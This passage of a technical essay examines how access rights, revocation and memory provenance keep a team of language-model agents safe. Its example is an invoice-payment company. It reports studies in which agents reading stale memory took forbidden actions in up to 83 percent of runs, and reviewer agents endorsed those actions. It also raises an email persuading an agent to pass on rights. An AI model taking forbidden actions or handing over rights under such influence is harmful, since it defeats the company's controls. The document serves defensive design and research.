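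Each agent must also make only the changes in its description. The proof of this may assume that the other agents comply. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* keeps the proof from being circular by requiring an agent to comply at each moment as long as all earlier changes by others were tolerable. The first change to break a guarantee would have to follow only tolerable changes, and the requirement rules that out. If the agent is a language model, the store has to enforce the guarantee, which it can do here with write contracts and version tests.

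### A newcomer that fails

Suppose the company adds an Archivist to format invoice amounts consistently. It may write the invoice text, but it has no access to the status or the bank details, so R1 and R2 hold. Because it is only supposed to change the formatting, it doesn't change the version number.

1. The Checker approves version 1, which asks for "€900,00", with a decimal comma.
2. The Archivist rewrites the amount as "€90,000".
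3. The version number is still 1, so the store starts the Payer.

The Archivist's change violates $V$, which the Checker and the Payer both rely on, so two of the Archivist's six comparisons fail before it handles an invoice. The company can fix this by having the store raise the version number whenever the text changes. The Archivist's changes then look like a Reader's, and nobody has to recheck the other agents.

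The comparisons cover only conditions that someone has written down. If one Checker rejects version 1 and another then approves it, nothing in the table fails and the Payer pays. A company that wants the rejection to stand must add to what a Checker tolerates the condition that no one later approves a version it has rejected, and make the store enforce it. The conditions also don't cover liveness, so a new Reader would still pass even if its constant corrections kept the Checker from finishing.

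### Can rights spread as agents create or empower others?

In the cases so far, the company decides what each newcomer may do, but agents may also start other agents or pass on their rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm can predict where a right will end up.

Harrison and colleagues added commands to the access matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. These can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (here an agent) or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it. A matrix is unsafe for a right if some series of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it. They advise deleting trusted subjects before testing for safety. Otherwise the invoice team's matrix would always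 test as unsafe, because an administrator can give anyone access to the status.

No algorithm can answer the question for every system. The proof builds a computer out of rights:

- Each subject represents one memory cell and owns the subject that represents the next.
- A right that a subject holds over itself records the symbol in its cell.
- Another right marks the cell where the machine is working and the state it is in.
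- The commands move these rights as the machine would, and create a subject whenever it needs another cell.

One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No general method can therefore predict this leak, just as none can predict whether an arbitrary program halts.

Creation provides the unlimited memory. Without it, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so an answer may take far too long. The problem is also decidable if each command performs a single operation, but then no command can create a helper and give it a right. Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". They also stress that their result does not rule out a proof for a particular system. (*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) reports that Tripunitara and Li later clarified the definitions and corrected several widely circulated proofs about this model.)

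The take-grant model gets a much better result by fixing the commands in advance. Testing whether an agent can obtain a right takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if agents can create new agents and objects without limit. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives the rules. An agent with the "take" right over something can take any right that thing holds. An agent with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the agent holds. Agents can also create new agents or objects and remove rights.

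The test is fast largely because the direction of a link between two agents turns out not to matter. Suppose the Reader has the grant right over a Helper, and the Helper may write the status. Rights seem to flow only from the Reader to the Helper, but they can also flow back:

1. The Reader creates a folder that can hold credentials, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The Reader gives the Helper the grant right over the folder.
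3. The Helper puts its right to write the status in the folder.
4. The Reader takes that right out.

Agents linked in this way can share every right that any of them has, provided they cooperate. Bishop also gives a test for theft, in which no owner of the right agrees to pass it on. The sharing test, which assumes cooperation, is safer for language-model agents because an email might persuade the Helper to cooperate.

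Restricting which agents can start others also helps. Bishop describes a decidable class in which a child never has more rights than its parent and no two types of agent can create each other, even through their descendants. The invoice company could let a Checker start helpers that read invoices, but forbid those helpers to start Checkers. If agents also cannot grant rights to existing agents, then by induction no descendant of the Reader can read the bank details directly. These limits cover the matrix but not triggers, so a helper that is allowed to write an invoice can still trigger the Checker.

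### Which guarantees survive a departure?

Removing an agent often leaves safety properties intact, because the larger team could already behave like the smaller one by leaving that agent idle, as with the extra Readers in the cutoff argument. Liveness properties are easier to break. If the only Checker leaves, R1 to R3 still hold but no supplier gets paid. Marmsoler's theorem similarly fails without a competent source.

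The argument that the system stays safe when an agent leaves requires that the original proof allowed that agent to do nothing. Suppose a Screener has an hour to object to each invoice, and the Payer pays if no objection arrives. Once the Screener leaves, no objections arrive and the Payer pays every invoice. The original proof no longer applies because it assumed that someone would check each invoice. R3 avoids this by requiring an approval instead of the absence of an objection.

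An agent that leaves while holding a lock causes a different problem. Suppose a Payer locks invoice 17, sends the money, and shuts down before recording the payment. If the lock stays in place, no other agent can finish the work. If it expires, another Payer finds no record of a payment and pays again. The bank would reject the second transfer if both Payers sent the same order number and the bank checked for duplicates. A lock can also expire while its holder is slow but still running, so the store should number each lock and refuse writes from the holder of an older one.

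The company must also end the agent's access, including its keys, its open sessions and any rights it passed on. If a Checker let a helper read invoices, revoking the Checker's right should normally also end the helper's, unless the helper has a second valid grant. *ResidualAuth* (2026) studies how much of the history of grants and revocations an agent's memory must retain. In one test case, the agent is authorized at step 32, but revoking one grant at step 65 makes its edit at step 66 unauthorized. A memory containing only "authorized" would not have enough information to determine this, so it has to keep the grants themselves.

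### What happens to the entries it wrote?

The old approvals can stand if the company replaces the Checker with a cheaper one. But if an attacker was steering the Checker, the company should withdraw the Checker's approval of every payment not yet made, along with anything other agents concluded from its notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery has to cover everything known to derive from a record, because summaries, cached plans and rules can preserve the record's influence after someone deletes it.

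Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, avoid some of this searching by checking permissions at each read. One graph records which agents each user may call at time $t$, and another records which resources each agent may use. Each memory $m$ carries a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it, $\text{authors}(m)$, and the resources they used, $\text{sources}(m)$. When agent $a$ serves user $u$, it can retrieve $m$ only if

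$$\text{authors}(m) \subseteq \text{callable}(u,t) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{sources}(m) \subseteq \text{usable}(a,t)$$

The right-hand sets are the agents that $u$ may call now and the resources that $a$ may use now. Suppose the Checker used the bank details to write a note, and an Auditor agent is working for an accountant:

| Situation | Contributing agents permitted | Resources permitted | Auditor sees the note |
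|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant may call the Checker, and the Auditor may use the bank details | yes | yes | yes |
| The company takes the bank details away from the Auditor | yes | no | no |
| The company removes the Checker from the graph | no | yes | no |

In the second row, revocation works as a company wants, because the note disappears without anyone having to find it. The result in the third row is useful after an attack but excessive after an ordinary retirement, because everything the Checker helped to write disappears for everyone. Summaries remain a weak point. If the Auditor summarized the note while it still had access, the summary must inherit "bank details" as a resource. It will stay visible after the revocation if the system records only the resources that the Auditor called directly.

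Rezazadeh and colleagues tested changes in permissions with five users and five agents, each agent responsible for one scientific collection. They asked the same 100 questions in each period, while the number of permitted user-agent pairs rose to as many as 25 and then fell. Accuracy rose and fell with that number, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. Since the questions repeated, the memory presumably still held answers from before the revocations, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the filter hid them. But the published measurements count calls to agents and resources, not leaked answers.

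Sharing memory also cut calls to resources by up to 61 percent in a test on news questions where all five users had full access, with average accuracy above 90 percent. It reduced calls in a test with unequal permissions too, but nobody could measure accuracy there because the 200 invented business questions had no reference answers.

### When a revoked fact keeps working

A company may need to revoke outdated facts as well as access rights. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with facts that were no longer valid. They gave each system an old policy, such as "one reviewer suffices" for releasing software, and a newer one that forbade what the old one allowed.

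Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned both policies and ranked the old one first every time. (mem0 did so only with its default filter turned off.) Agents then took the forbidden action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials. The researchers compared several remedies on these two systems:

| Remedy | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt tells the agent to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
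| A filter checks the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| The store withholds revoked records | 0% |

The prompt helped little because the agent received only the text of each policy, with nothing to show which was outdated. The store's filter needs a reliable label, which is often missing. When the policy change arrived as ordinary text, three of the systems never recorded the revocation. Zep recorded some revocations but did not show the label to the application.

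A filter that removes an old policy from memory can still let through decisions based on that policy. In a further experiment on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took decisions that agents had made by following the old policy and stored them as new, current records. Later agents read memory through the filter that had previously reduced forbidden actions to zero, yet they took the forbidden action in 71.6 to 83.1 percent of runs, because the filter removed the policy but kept the decisions marked as current. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal intake instead, it stored only 12 percent of them, and later agents took the forbidden action in 7.5 to 12.8 percent of runs.

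Using a second agent as a reviewer was a poor safeguard. When an executor had taken the forbidden action, a reviewer that queried the same store with its own question chose that action 96.3 percent of the time. The reviewer still chose it 81.7 percent of the time when the executor's decision was not in the store, so most of the agreement came from both agents reading the same old policy. Filtering every agent's reads from the start prevented the error altogether.

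If the invoice company withdraws a Checker's approvals, it also has to look for unsent payment orders and for notes such as "this supplier is reliable". Provenance links make that search possible where the writers recorded them, as in the chains that Margalit and colleagues reconstructed. The links don't undo what an agent has already read into its context or sent to an outsider. The company can restart the affected agents with an empty context, but it can't take back an account number that a supplier has already received.

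### A new model under an old identity

Companies replace models more often than they redesign teams. If the new model uses the old Checker's account, the store gives it the same rights and sees no change. What needs checking depends on how the company established each guarantee:

| Basis of the guarantee | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| The store refuses forbidden operations | Still holds |
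| A proof let the agent do anything its rights allow | Still holds |
| Tests showed that the Checker rarely approves a wrong amount | Test again |
| The Checker has always made one tool call at a time | Test again, or make the software enforce it |

A more capable model is not always safer in a given role. In the revocation tests, xAI's Grok-4-Fast took the forbidden action in 15.0 percent of trials and the larger Grok-4 in 52.2 percent, with the same stores and scenarios. Across nine models, the rate ranged from 15 to 60 percent, and Shen and colleagues found no connection between the rate and a model's capability tier. With the store's filter on, no model took the forbidden action, so a company using it could have switched models without changing this result.

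A check that the store performs can also fail when a new model keeps the old one's identity. Suppose the store has recorded that the Checker read version 2 of an invoice, and the company then changes the model. The new model starts with an empty context, finds a note that reads "version 2 looks fine", and approves the invoice. The store accepts the approval because its record shows that "the Checker" has read that version, although the new model never has. The store should therefore mark all undecided invoices as unread whenever the model changes or its context is cleared. A new prompt or set of tools can change behavior just as much, so the log should record the exact configuration behind each approval.

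### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies have not settled what an agent's identity should include. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask whether identity data should be fixed or change with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They list existing standards that might help:

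| Standard | Possible use in a changing team |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and revokes identities across several systems |
| OAuth | Issues tokens that carry limited permissions |
| NGAC | Decides access from attributes and can change policies when an event occurs |

NCCoE's proposed project covers agents inside an organization and leaves unknown agents from outside for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a future step.

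*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft protocol with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, would give each agent an identifier that is never reassigned, so a new agent could not accidentally inherit a departed agent's history. A service that trusts the platform hosting the agents would also accept new agents without an administrator registering them first, and its own policy would determine what they may do. For the invoice company, that policy should give an unknown agent no access to the four fields until someone has assigned it a role.

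The draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it has many competitors. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for agent authorization, both named AAuth, and a separate effort in an IETF working group to show how existing technologies could fit together.
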